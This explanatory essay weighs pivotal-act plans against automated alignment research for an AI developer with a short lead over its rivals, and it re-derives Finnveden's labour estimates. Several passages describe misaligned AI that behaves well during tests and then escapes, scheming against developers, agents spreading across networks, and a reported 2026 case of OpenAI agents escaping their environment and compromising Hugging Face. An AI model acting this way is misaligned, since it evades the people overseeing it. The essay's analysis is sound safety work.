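# How much time pivotal-act and automated-alignment-research plans need in an AI race

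## The two plans and what each has to do in time

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Researchers who expect AI to become far more capable than people have long asked what the first developer with a powerful and trustworthy system should do with it, given that others will soon have similar systems. One answer is to use it for a *pivotal act*, a single decisive action that keeps anyone else from building an AI that causes a catastrophe. Another is *automated alignment research*, in which the developer sets its AI to work on alignment, hoping to learn how to make more dangerous systems safe before they arrive. Each plan has a deadline, but the two take different amounts of time, and different things can bring their deadlines forward.

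### Why one careful developer is not enough

A misaligned system has aims that differ from those its developers intended. This can happen even when developers are careful, because they train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it. The system produces answers or actions, people or other programs score them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. A system can earn a high score by pursuing what the scorers intended or by producing whatever they like to see, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. The method also needs scorers who can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so training methods that rely on human supervision will not work for such systems.

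When a weak system has a fault, developers can notice it, switch the system off and train it again. But a system that can plan, and whose aims differ from its developers' aims, has a reason to behave well during tests and get out of reach afterwards, because it will achieve less of what it aims at if they correct it. In an essay reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sketches how agents could get out of reach by earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks. There would then be no single machine to switch off. If the system also outmatches the people trying to stop it, they cannot undo the first mistake or learn from it.

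In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a simple model in which every developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful system it could build safely. Each developer has to keep its frontier within its safety range. An earlier essay in the same series compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched, so the explorer has to wait for a heat lamp to melt the slime ahead. Carlsmith's analogy has only one explorer. If a second explorer doesn't wait, the first gains very little by waiting, because the gas would reach them both.

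Competition makes this worse. Carlsmith points out that each developer may fear that the other will gain power or market share, and so has an incentive to take more risk than it would alone.

As of December 2026, AI agents already do some alignment research on their own. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models in response. The US Treasury Secretary rejected a wider halt, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

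### What each plan proposes

A pivotal act is a single large action, taken with an advanced AI, that prevents others from building an AI that causes catastrophe. For example, a developer might use its AI to find every large training run in the world and halt any that would produce a dangerous model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the idea, argues that a much weaker action would not be enough.

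The term originally had a wider meaning. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In one of its examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each copy about 27 years to think about alignment in a single day. Rivals don't have to stop work, and the copies might still fail, but they would think much faster than everyone else. Curing cancer does not count, because AI development would go on as before. Arbital compares that development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where the aces are superintelligences (AI systems far beyond human ability), some good and some disastrous. Dealing 1% more slowly changes nothing important. A pivotal act stops the deal or changes the remaining aces from mostly bad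 to mostly good.

Many people who worry about AI dislike the idea of a pivotal act. *Pivotal act intentions*, an essay against it, describes the plan as forcibly shutting down all other projects, even if nonviolently, and argues that institutions harm themselves by espousing it. Carlsmith objects instead that looking for one dramatic act can mislead, because the world might become safe through many smaller improvements, none decisive, made by many people and AI systems.

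Automated alignment research is research on making AI systems safe and trustworthy that AI systems mostly do themselves. In an early example from the AI company Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again. They gave the agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This problem matters for alignment because people will be the weaker teacher once AI becomes more capable than they are. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), the agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak teaching loses, against 23% for two human researchers. The agents could measure their progress because the problem came with a numerical score, which much alignment research lacks.

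The larger hope is that this kind of research can build on its own results. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, described training a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then having it figure out how to align superintelligence.

### A leader six months ahead

The *lead* is the time the nearest rivals would need to reach the leader's present level of AI capability. If on 1 January the leader finishes a system that can do the work of an expert researcher, and its nearest rival will have an equally capable system on 1 July, the lead is six months. The lead is a poor measure of how far apart the two systems are on any test. If AI research speeds up for both developers, the lead can stay at six months while the gap in ability grows, because both make more progress each month. If someone steals the leader's model, the lead disappears almost immediately.

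The January system is good enough to do research, and the leader's safeguards are good enough to contain it. It is therefore in the *human-level window*, the period in which AI can do expert-level research but cannot yet overpower its developers. Carlsmith calls roughly the same zone a "sweet spot" and notes that its upper edge depends on people's defences as well as on the AI. A developer with tight computer security and close monitoring can safely use a system that would be too dangerous for a less careful developer. The window may not exist, since an AI might become good at breaking into computers before it becomes good at alignment research. Carlsmith is not confident that anyone will benefit from this zone, especially for long.

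The *dangerous successor* is a more capable system that comes after the window and, if misaligned, could cause a catastrophe its makers could not stop. It might be well behaved, but its makers would have to know this before they ran it. Suppose the leader could have such a system ready by 1 April.

A step of that size in three months is plausible because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. The January system can do capabilities research as well as safety research. If the leader uses it for capabilities, it helps to build a better system, which then does the same job better and faster. Carlsmith contrasts this capability loop with a safety loop, in which safe AI labour improves alignment and so gives people safe access to more capable AI labour. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or hold it back.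 *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. People describe it by how long it takes, such as weeks, a year or a decade, and a stronger capability loop makes it shorter.

Instead of feeding that loop, the leader can *burn the lead*, which means halting or slowing its own capability work and using the time until rivals catch up for safety research. If it halts on 1 January, it can put its researchers, its chips and the system it has in January to work on alignment until July. If it instead continues at half the rival's pace, and the rival's pace stays constant, the rival catches up after a year, but the leader's own systems keep getting more dangerous in the meantime.

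*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises a plan of this type for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company keeps developing its AI until the AI is capable enough, in principle, to take over both AI development and safety work. It then pauses and spends most of its lead on making that AI trustworthy. According to the roadmap, AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, because so little time and effort are available.

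The company is supposed to end the pause with part of its lead left for the *handoff*, the point at which developers let AI systems run the work of building and aligning later systems. In the version in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), the AIs also make the strategic decisions and deal with outside dangers, including rival projects. They need time for this, as people would. Redwood Research guesses that AIs that start out trustworthy and competent would have a better than 90% chance of managing with about a month. A leader that accepted this guess would pause from January to the end of May and hand off with June left for the AIs to do this work.

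Handoff does not have to be a formal event. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) compares it to a child king trusting a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would need to study the Vizier. Developers could end up in the same position without choosing it, because the AIs work too fast for people to follow, and the roadmap predicts that companies will do roughly this.

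### Two limits on the time

How long the leader has depends on how long it takes rivals to be able to do what the leader can do, and how long it is until the leader's own next system is too dangerous to use. In the example, the first is six months and the second is three.

Lumping these together as "time left" is a mistake, because the leader has much more control over when the successor arrives than over when the rival catches up. The leader can delay the successor by waiting to train it, but it can delay the rival only by guarding its secrets better, striking a deal or stopping the rival outright.

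The time available for a pivotal act depends mainly on the rival. If the leader's January system is strong enough to carry out the act, the leader doesn't need to build a successor. It then has until July, minus preparation time, before the rival has an equally strong system, which the rival could use to resist or could develop further with less care. If the January system is too weak, the leader must first train a more capable one, quite possibly the very system it has no good reason to trust, and the training time counts against the same six months.

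*Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024) argues that even if a limited AI succeeded in removing all time pressure from outside the winning project, pressure from inside it might still leave little time.

Automated alignment research depends on both answers. If the leader keeps developing at full speed, its lead stays at six months, but the successor is ready in April, so the January system has three months to work out how to make it safe. If the leader stops in January, the research can continue past April. But the rival catches up in July and, if it then moves as fast as the leader could have, has a dangerous successor by October. Pausing gives the leader a later deadline, but one that depends on the rival's next system, which the leader doesn't control.

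The research also has to do more than succeed inside one company, since the rival will build its own successor. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the solution depends on how much of a burden the new safety methods place on developers. If the burden is small, the leader can give the methods away and expect rivals to use them. If it is large, rivals who are racing hard will turn them down, and the leader has to stay ahead while bearing the burden itself, persuade governments to restrain those rivals, or sabotage their projects. Sabotage on that scale would be a pivotal act, so a developer that starts with automated research may still need one.

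## The case for acting first with a pivotal act

Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act has to come before almost everything else people might want from advanced AI. He explained why in a 2022 list of reasons to expect human extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. In seven consecutive items, he argues from the danger of a single mistake to the need for one decisive action.

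### From one critical try to one decisive act

The list sets a low bar for alignment. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His colleague Rob Bensinger describes the target as an AI that people could safely ask to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells. Human engineers can't do this, but it is one task with a clear end, and the AI doesn't have to share everything people care about. Bensinger hopes that a system aligned this well could keep anyone else from destroying the world, which would give people decades to work out the rest.

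Yudkowsky argues that even this is hard, because developers have to get it right the first time they run a system strong enough to kill everyone. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

Developers also have a deadline. Chips that can run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing the results. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. If all the big developers held back together, they would only postpone this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped almost completely worldwide. He says that a deadline with unlimited retries would be a terrible problem by historical standards, as would a single try with unlimited time, and developers face both limits at once.

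Yudkowsky compares building only weak systems to building a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. So the first developer able to build a dangerous system has to use it to stop the others while there are still few of them.

A pivotal act requires a dangerous machine. A system able to stop every rival project would have general abilities that it could use for other ends, just as an algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. It would be capable of killing everyone, and its operators would be relying on its design to prevent that. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively keep it stable.

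His time figures vary from passage to passage. The rival destroys the world "six months later" in several places, a year later in others, two years later in another, and in one sentence after "six months or three years". Elsewhere he gives a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors have AGI, and calls that the best case. He doesn't derive any of these numbers from a count of rivals or a measured gap between them, so they are guesses by someone who has thought about the subject for a long time. The general argument holds across this range, because it needs only that some careless rival gets AGI before the world is ready. The range matters much more for the plan, since a developer that needs eighteen months to prepare its act would succeed if rivals took three years and fail if they took six months.

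### Whether a weak act could be enough

A *weak pivotal act* is one that an AI could perform while still too limited to be dangerous, and that would stop later systems from destroying the world. Such an act would make the plan much less frightening, but Yudkowsky says that none exists.

Yudkowsky reasons that if people could stop all dangerous AI projects without a powerful AI, they could do it today. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are unwilling and about as capable as they are. The AI therefore has to do something its makers could not have worked out themselves, and a system that can do that is too capable to be safe just by being weak. His example of the power required is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he would not actually do this, and offers it as a mild overestimate because he considers every act that would work to be politically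 unmentionable. For contrast, he imagines using a language model to post scientifically literate arguments online, which might improve public debate but would not stop a rival from training its model.

Part of this argument relies on nobody having named a weak act that convinces him. The rest gives too little attention to systems that do ordinary work in very large quantities. People's inability to do something now does not show that only a superhuman mind could do it. A million copies of an AI system as capable as a competent engineer could repair insecure software or check compliance with a treaty on a scale that no government can staff today, and no single copy would need abilities its makers lack. Such work might still fail to stop a determined rival, and a million copies acting together might themselves be dangerous.

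In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the sequel to his essay against pivotal act intentions, Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that anything strong enough to stop all other AGI projects cannot be safe merely because it is weak. But he draws the opposite lesson, that no single actor should try to stop all the others.

### When a lead becomes a decisive advantage

A developer needs a great deal of power to carry out an act that others will resist, and one six months ahead of its rivals may or may not have enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called having enough power a *decisive strategic advantage*. His definition, as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, requires technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". A pivotal act might need somewhat less, since its purpose is to stop one kind of project,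 but the developer would still have to be able to prevail against any powerful states that opposed it.

Bostrom compares the leader's lead with the length of the takeoff. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts three months, it goes from human level to far beyond it before its rival reaches human level. If takeoff lasts five years and progress is steady, the same lead leaves the rival only a tenth of the takeoff behind, with years to copy, buy or steal what it lacks. Bostrom therefore expects a takeoff of days or weeks to produce a single winner and one of decades to produce several strong competitors. For takeoffs lasting months or a few years, the result depends on how large the lead is.

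Earlier technology races suggest leads of months to a few years are normal. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the United States. The United States launched a satellite about four months after Sputnik and put a person in orbit ten months after Yuri Gagarin's flight. Leads of this length would be ample if takeoff lasted weeks, but would help very little if it lasted decades.

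The atomic bomb also shows that a lead doesn't automatically turn into dominance. The United States had no nuclear rival for four years and did not take over the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Grace (2014), readers argued over whether it could have. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to. An AI company is usually more like the small group than the country.

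In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how far ahead a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to pull. If it became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would account for a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% of the resources that mattered, for instance if AI research capacity became the most important one. Without a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

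Another participant thought this requirement was too high, since a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole world if it can control the right part of it, such as the armed forces. Also, the largest AI developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller multiple. Even so, a short lead is enough only if AI improves very quickly during that lead, which people who expect pivotal acts to be feasible usually think it will.

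### How long a lead the careful developer needs

A fast takeoff helps whichever developer gets there first, which may not be the careful one. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that cuts every possible corner and one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. He proposes that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is time that a project can't save by having more people work in parallel. The careful project would need at least six extra months if the reckless one would take a year, and at least two extra years if the reckless one would take four years or longer.

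The support for the claim that careful AI development takes longer comes mostly from ordinary engineering. NASA has written almost entirely bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs a lot of extra testing. Yudkowsky suggests that surgeons probably take at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would on equally complex plants if killing 10% of the plants were acceptable. For AI, he expects a careful team to build monitoring tools, hold long conversations with the system about what it expects its actions to do, and stop work whenever something strange happens. If a person has to approve each important step, the project can't move faster than that person can review the steps.

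These comparisons make some delay very likely. They are weaker evidence of how long it will be, because several of them concern money or effort, and a rich developer can often pay for extra work even when it can't accept a delay. The 50% figure is an experienced person's intuition about how such projects go.

In July 2017, Nate Soares, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, wrote a list of ways a project could go wrong, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagines a team that could have its system recursively improving itself within a year if it didn't care about the consequences. In one scenario, the team wants to add alarms that go off when the system thinks about certain subjects, but nobody can read its thoughts, and making them readable means rebuilding large parts of the system. In another, the team trained the system with rewards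 and now wants to give it a goal that has no reward signal. In a third, the planned pivotal act turns out to require detailed modelling of human psychology, which the team considers unsafe, so it has to choose another act and retrain the system. Soares expects repairs like these to take many months. A quick patch could be worse than none, because if the team keeps removing the symptoms, the alarms eventually stop while the underlying fault remains.

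Soares warns that the list is narrow and that the trouble may start earlier. A team might see clear signs that its system would try to kill everyone and have no idea how to change it. The introduction to the published list says that he and Yudkowsky want a careful group to reach AGI with more than a year of lead time, counting any lead from ideas it has kept private. Soares estimated the repair times with human programmers in mind, so they may be shorter if AI systems can do much of the rebuilding. But a reckless rival can use the same help, so the careful team's delay relative to that rival might shrink much less.

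The longest lead, two years, comes from *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, an informal document by Yudkowsky from November 2017. It lists what a project would need to be worth joining: trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, people who understand how hard alignment is, secrecy about its research, protection from spies, and the resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious projects. When Yudkowsky grades these requirements, he calls resources adequate only if the project has a two-year lead and it isn't obvious that competitors could catch up by concentrating on the same goal.

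This is because he expects a dangerous period of at least a year when the developer has an AGI but can't yet align it well enough for even a minimal act. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world. On this estimate, the leader in the earlier example, six months ahead of its rival, would still be working on its system when the rival caught up.

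The interval is also why secrecy matters so much in this plan. If the code leaks to several governments, Yudkowsky expects at least one of them to use it, because each will fear the others. Leaked ideas would be nearly as bad. He estimates that a rival who knew the main lessons would need a tenth of the labour, and less time, to build an AGI that nobody can align. An adequate project would therefore keep its code on machines with no outside connection, screen its staff as governments do for security clearances, and tell people only what they need for their work. Stealing the code undetected should take a major government unusual effort.

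The plan still needs time after the act. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first useful AGI remains well below true superintelligence and could not defend itself against one. Its operators have to supervise it constantly and watch every other project closely enough to prevent an unrestricted superintelligence. Destroying hardware would give them only as much time as others need to replace it. He expects this arrangement to leave a single authority able to veto any use of superhuman AI, so he wants to know a lot about the people in command before anyone begins.

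### Whether planning the act shortens the lead

Critch's main objection in *Pivotal act intentions* is to what the plan does to a company in the years before the act. The company would be planning to shut down every other AGI project by force, which could mean sabotage, threats or a campaign to turn the law against its competitors. He argues that it has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions stop trusting it, and as it grows, its own staff stop trusting one another. If it does get a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to act before someone else can shut it down or prepare a defence.

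Staff also change jobs, and they take the plan with them. Competitors who learn that the company may act against their hardware will try to shorten its lead, which could leave less time to carry out the plan. Critch offers no historical case, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But it doesn't depend on whether Yudkowsky is right about the danger, because rivals need only believe that the company intends to carry out the plan.

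Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably cause it. He denies that the first developer must therefore destroy the others' hardware. Before it has AGI, a company will probably have systems with surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should have the means to shut down runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan the shutdown.

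In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes how many parties could build such a defence together. States and companies would make the internet much more secure, and each would install, in its own territory, equipment that can disable machines running rogue AI. Nobody would have to change the whole world at once. Critch admits that this means solving a great many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict success.

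Yudkowsky replied under the essay that the proposal seemed less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the equipment, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about destroying all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He also challenged Critch to get a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned that research, even though its danger is much easier to see and no giant industry depends on it.

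The comparison counts against easy optimism about regulation, but it doesn't show that a secret project would do better. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, discussed the comparison with Critch, who told him he was judging the act in isolation and ignoring the fear and panic a project would cause while preparing for it. Wentworth replied that he understood the argument, but that what matters is which route is more likely to prevent extinction. He thought acting alone was more likely to succeed by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react, but he gave no calculation to support this.

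Bensinger replies that a norm against pivotal acts might make each careful project less likely to cause a disaster itself but leave the world more exposed to a careless one. He compares this to American regulators blocking many COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from bad tests but led to much more harm because people went untested. He expects careful projects to be at a large speed disadvantage already, so he doesn't want to add any step that alignment doesn't require. He welcomes Critch's idea of a distributed process, but he objects to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because people would then plan badly if they turned out to need one.

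A company could take a middle position. It could avoid organising itself around a plan to attack its competitors, but still think about what it would do if it found itself far ahead. This distinction probably wouldn't reassure its competitors much.

### Whether many smaller changes could replace the act

Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list, that it "seems misguided". He argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways at once, without any one of them being decisive. They can speed up alignment research and give convincing demonstrations of what unaligned AI would do. They can also use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the unclaimed opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If trustworthy systems already protect the vulnerable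 computers and do the profitable work, a new dangerous system has far fewer opportunities to exploit.

Christiano agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the world could go from being greatly affected by AI to being unrecognisable within years or even months. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the order in which AI will gain abilities. He expects AI to become useful for research gradually, so that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. An AI able to overpower humanity with some exotic technology would then appear in a world already full of slightly weaker systems.

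In a separate exchange, Christiano said he wanted aligned systems to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned ones could, so that people could hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. Bensinger answered that equal ability is not enough if attacking is easier than defending. He thought that even if aligned systems exactly matched the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, people would need to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die.

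Christiano responded that counting five calendar years understates the time available. If machines do most of the world's thinking, and do it at least ten times as fast as people do now, a few calendar years would contain decades' worth of research and negotiation. People and their AI systems could use that time to improve defences, agree treaties and perhaps build stronger international institutions. In his view, people who doubt that much could change between 2045 and 2047 are assuming that humans will still be doing the work.

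But the dangerous technologies arrive just as quickly. Christiano's alternative therefore depends on defenders receiving enough of the extra thinking, and on governments being willing to act on what AI systems find. Elections and treaties don't speed up just because research does. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts is about takeoff. If one system can jump far ahead within days, the gradual alternative has little time to work. But the leader will struggle to gain the overwhelming power that a pivotal act requires if abilities spread widely at each stage.

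### What rivals do before the leader is ready

In Yudkowsky's list, the deadline is the date when a rival can build its own dangerous AI, but a rival state may act against the developer before then. Christiano points out that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly and how effectively governments would respond. He therefore thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to work.

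In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten imagines the United States on course to have superintelligence three months before China. If both countries expect superintelligence to be decisive, the United States has a strong incentive to use it at once, and China has a strong incentive to prevent that. China might consider attacking American data centres, which it could do without an AI and before the United States had superintelligence to defend itself with.

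In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a national strategy built on this expectation. They argue that rival states would sabotage any project bidding for dominance, and they want governments to use that threat as a deterrent. Intelligence agencies would look for destabilising projects, and states would disrupt them if necessary. The threat is credible because a large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. But it might not always deter a leader, who could expect sabotage and move the work somewhere safer, and a state could mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance.

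If a rival only wants to catch up, a developer is much better placed two years ahead than six months ahead. But a visible two-year lead also gives a state prepared to use force two years to sabotage the project. This is why Yudkowsky emphasizes secrecy, though secrecy rules out the public demonstrations that Critch and Christiano hope will win support for regulation. Secrecy may also alarm a foreign government more than openness would, since that government would have to guess how close the developer was.

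Bensinger rejects the charge that a pivotal act amounts to taking over the world. He argues that people who seized power in the past did so for their own benefit, whereas here everyone dies if nobody acts, and everyone gains about as much no matter who acts. This argument could justify the act to someone who already accepts its premises. A foreign government would have to accept them too, and then trust a company it can't inspect to give up most of the power it had just won.

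Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely on a careful leader. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it doesn't matter who wins the race, because an AI doesn't pick up the preferences of the people closest to it. They think AI researchers understand their systems so poorly that even the most careful developer would almost certainly fail. They now want the world to stop the race.

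## The case for spending a short lead on automated alignment research

Automated alignment research needs a less powerful AI than a pivotal act does. The system has to be good at research, but it doesn't have to prevail against states, and its developers can keep it in their own data centres while it works. But research takes time, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals has little to spare. Supporters of the plan think AI systems could do so much work in those months that even a short lead would be very valuable.

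### From an automated researcher to a planned stop

Leike set out the basic idea in 2022. He argued that people need to build one system that is good at alignment research and trustworthy enough to help with it, and that system can help them align the next one. On this view, they don't have to work out for themselves how to align superintelligence.

In July 2023, OpenAI made the idea a company goal. It gave a new team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, four years and a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to solve the main technical problems. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a vast scale. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if other researchers also found the evidence convincing, but it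 disbanded the team within a year.

Leike told AXRP that he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up the research. If people do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, and if they do a thousandth, at most a thousand times. He expected AI to learn to run experiments without much help from alignment researchers, because everyone in the industry wants that. He thought his team should concentrate on automating decisions about which experiments are worth running, which is harder because experts still disagree about the basics of alignment.

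The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a system that is creative enough for this work, can plan, and knows a lot about how AI goes wrong might already be dangerous, in which case aligning it would be most of the problem. Leike answered that nobody knows in advance which abilities will come first, but developers can measure them. For example, they can test how well a model can copy itself out of the company's computers and compare that with how much it helps with research. He also thought a company could break the research into small tasks that don't require the AI to pursue long-term goals.

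Working this way would make the AI less capable, which is part of the *safety tax*, the extra time, extra money or lost capability that comes from building a system safely. Leike thought a company could accept a high tax on an automated researcher, because that system doesn't have to compete for customers. But it has to produce results before rivals catch up, so the tax can't be so high that the AI hardly speeds up research.

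The 2023 plan did not include a stop. Leike said the AI might also improve its own capabilities, but he pointed out that large training runs take months, during which the company could use its existing system for alignment. He added that the same amount of AI labour would help alignment more, because far fewer people work on it than on making AI more capable. This is true, but if a company divides its AI labour in proportion to its staff, both fields speed up by the same factor and alignment stays as far behind as before.

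*What's the short timeline plan?*, a later proposal by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, considers a company in more of a hurry. The company expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. It keeps its best model away from the public, uses it to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and then applies the results to its next system. The plan works only if nobody can steal the model and the first AI that greatly speeds up research can't get away with *scheming*, which means secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* proposes a similar approach for a single responsible developer, which it calls Magma.

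The current version of the plan adds a stop. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they require. In Plan A, international cooperation gives the world ten years, and in Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, which it spends on reducing misalignment risk.

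In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is following a plan like this. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause and use its lead for alignment research, and finally let AI improve itself rapidly and "gamble on a pivotal act". CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead may be less than a month, but credits it with having all its steps worked out, which very few other plans do.

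### How much research a month of lead could buy

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 how much AI labour a short lead would provide. He imagined a coalition of cautious developers that keeps up with its rivals until any further advance would create a serious risk of AI takeover. The coalition then stops all work on capabilities and uses the chips that trained its latest model to run copies of that model, all working on alignment.

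To count the copies, Finnveden assumed that training had used a quarter of the world's early-2023 stock of AI chips for a year. Those chips could perform about 10²¹ operations a second at full capacity, and about half that in practice. A year at the practical rate is enough to train a model with 11 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. The chips could therefore produce about 23 million tokens a second, which he rounded to 20 million.

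He then assumed that 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work. He split the tokens across ten parallel streams, which together make up one simulated researcher, and guessed that each stream produces 50 tokens a second. The ten streams therefore produce 500 tokens a second, equal to five seconds of human work. He multiplied this by three because the machines run day and night, while he counted a human working day as eight hours. At that rate, each simulated researcher does 15 months of work in one calendar month.

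Finnveden concludes that each month of lead is worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, but his inputs imply about three times as many researchers.

| | As Finnveden prints it | From 20 million tokens a second | From 23 million tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams running at once | not given | 400,000 | 460,000 |
| Simulated researchers | 15,000 | 40,000 | 46,000 |
| Months of work by each, per month of lead | 15 | 15 | 15 |
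| Total researcher-years per month of lead | 18,750 | 50,000 | 57,500 |

The difference seems to come from the adjustment for an eight-hour day. At 100 tokens per second of research, 23 million tokens a second amount to 230,000 seconds of research every second. Dividing that by 15 gives his 15,000, but the 15 includes a factor of three for working day and night that the 230,000 does not include. Dividing instead by five, the speed of each simulated researcher before that adjustment, gives 46,000.

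The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Finnveden says he "more-or-less made up" the figure of 100 tokens per second of research. If it were 1,000, the total would be ten times smaller. The extra tokens could come from running 100 streams per researcher instead of ten, which would leave a tenth as many researchers, each as fast as before. If each of the ten streams instead had to produce ten times as many tokens, the number of researchers would stay the same, but each would do only six weeks of work in a month. This second case would be worse for problems in which each step depends on the one before. A commenter on the estimate adds that a system this slow would be harder to train, because it might produce a million tokens before anyone could tell whether it had done well.

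The number of researchers is also a poor measure of how far they could take a single line of work. At 15 months of work per calendar month, each would complete less than four years of work in a three-month pause. A century of research in under a year would therefore require faster systems or problems that thousands of researchers can work on at once.

More computing power would raise the numbers a lot. Finnveden considers a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power, in four months instead of twelve. Developers usually split extra computing power between a larger model and more training data, so this model would be about 32 times as large. Each token would take 32 times as much computing power, but the coalition would have 3,000 times as many chips. It could run about 100 times as many copies, or 1.5 million researchers using his printed figure and more than four million using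 the corrected one. If the coalition also found safe ways to make its models more efficient during the pause, he thinks it could get between ten and 1,000 times as many hours of research.

All these totals are based on the assumption that a fixed number of tokens can replace a researcher. Finnveden calls this unrealistic, because AI systems have different strengths from people. They may do some parts of the work with very little compute and others badly or not at all, and those weak areas would then limit how fast the research goes. People may also be unable to check so much research. The estimate is better read as an upper limit on the available labour than as a forecast of progress, but the limit is high enough that a lead of a few months could be valuable even if most of the labour were wasted.

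### What has to go right before the stop

The coalition must still have its lead when it stops, so it can't let its technology leak. If someone steals its model, the coalition will mainly have let careless developers build superintelligence sooner. Secrecy is difficult for a company that has to pay for its training runs by selling access to the model, because that access can reveal how the model works.

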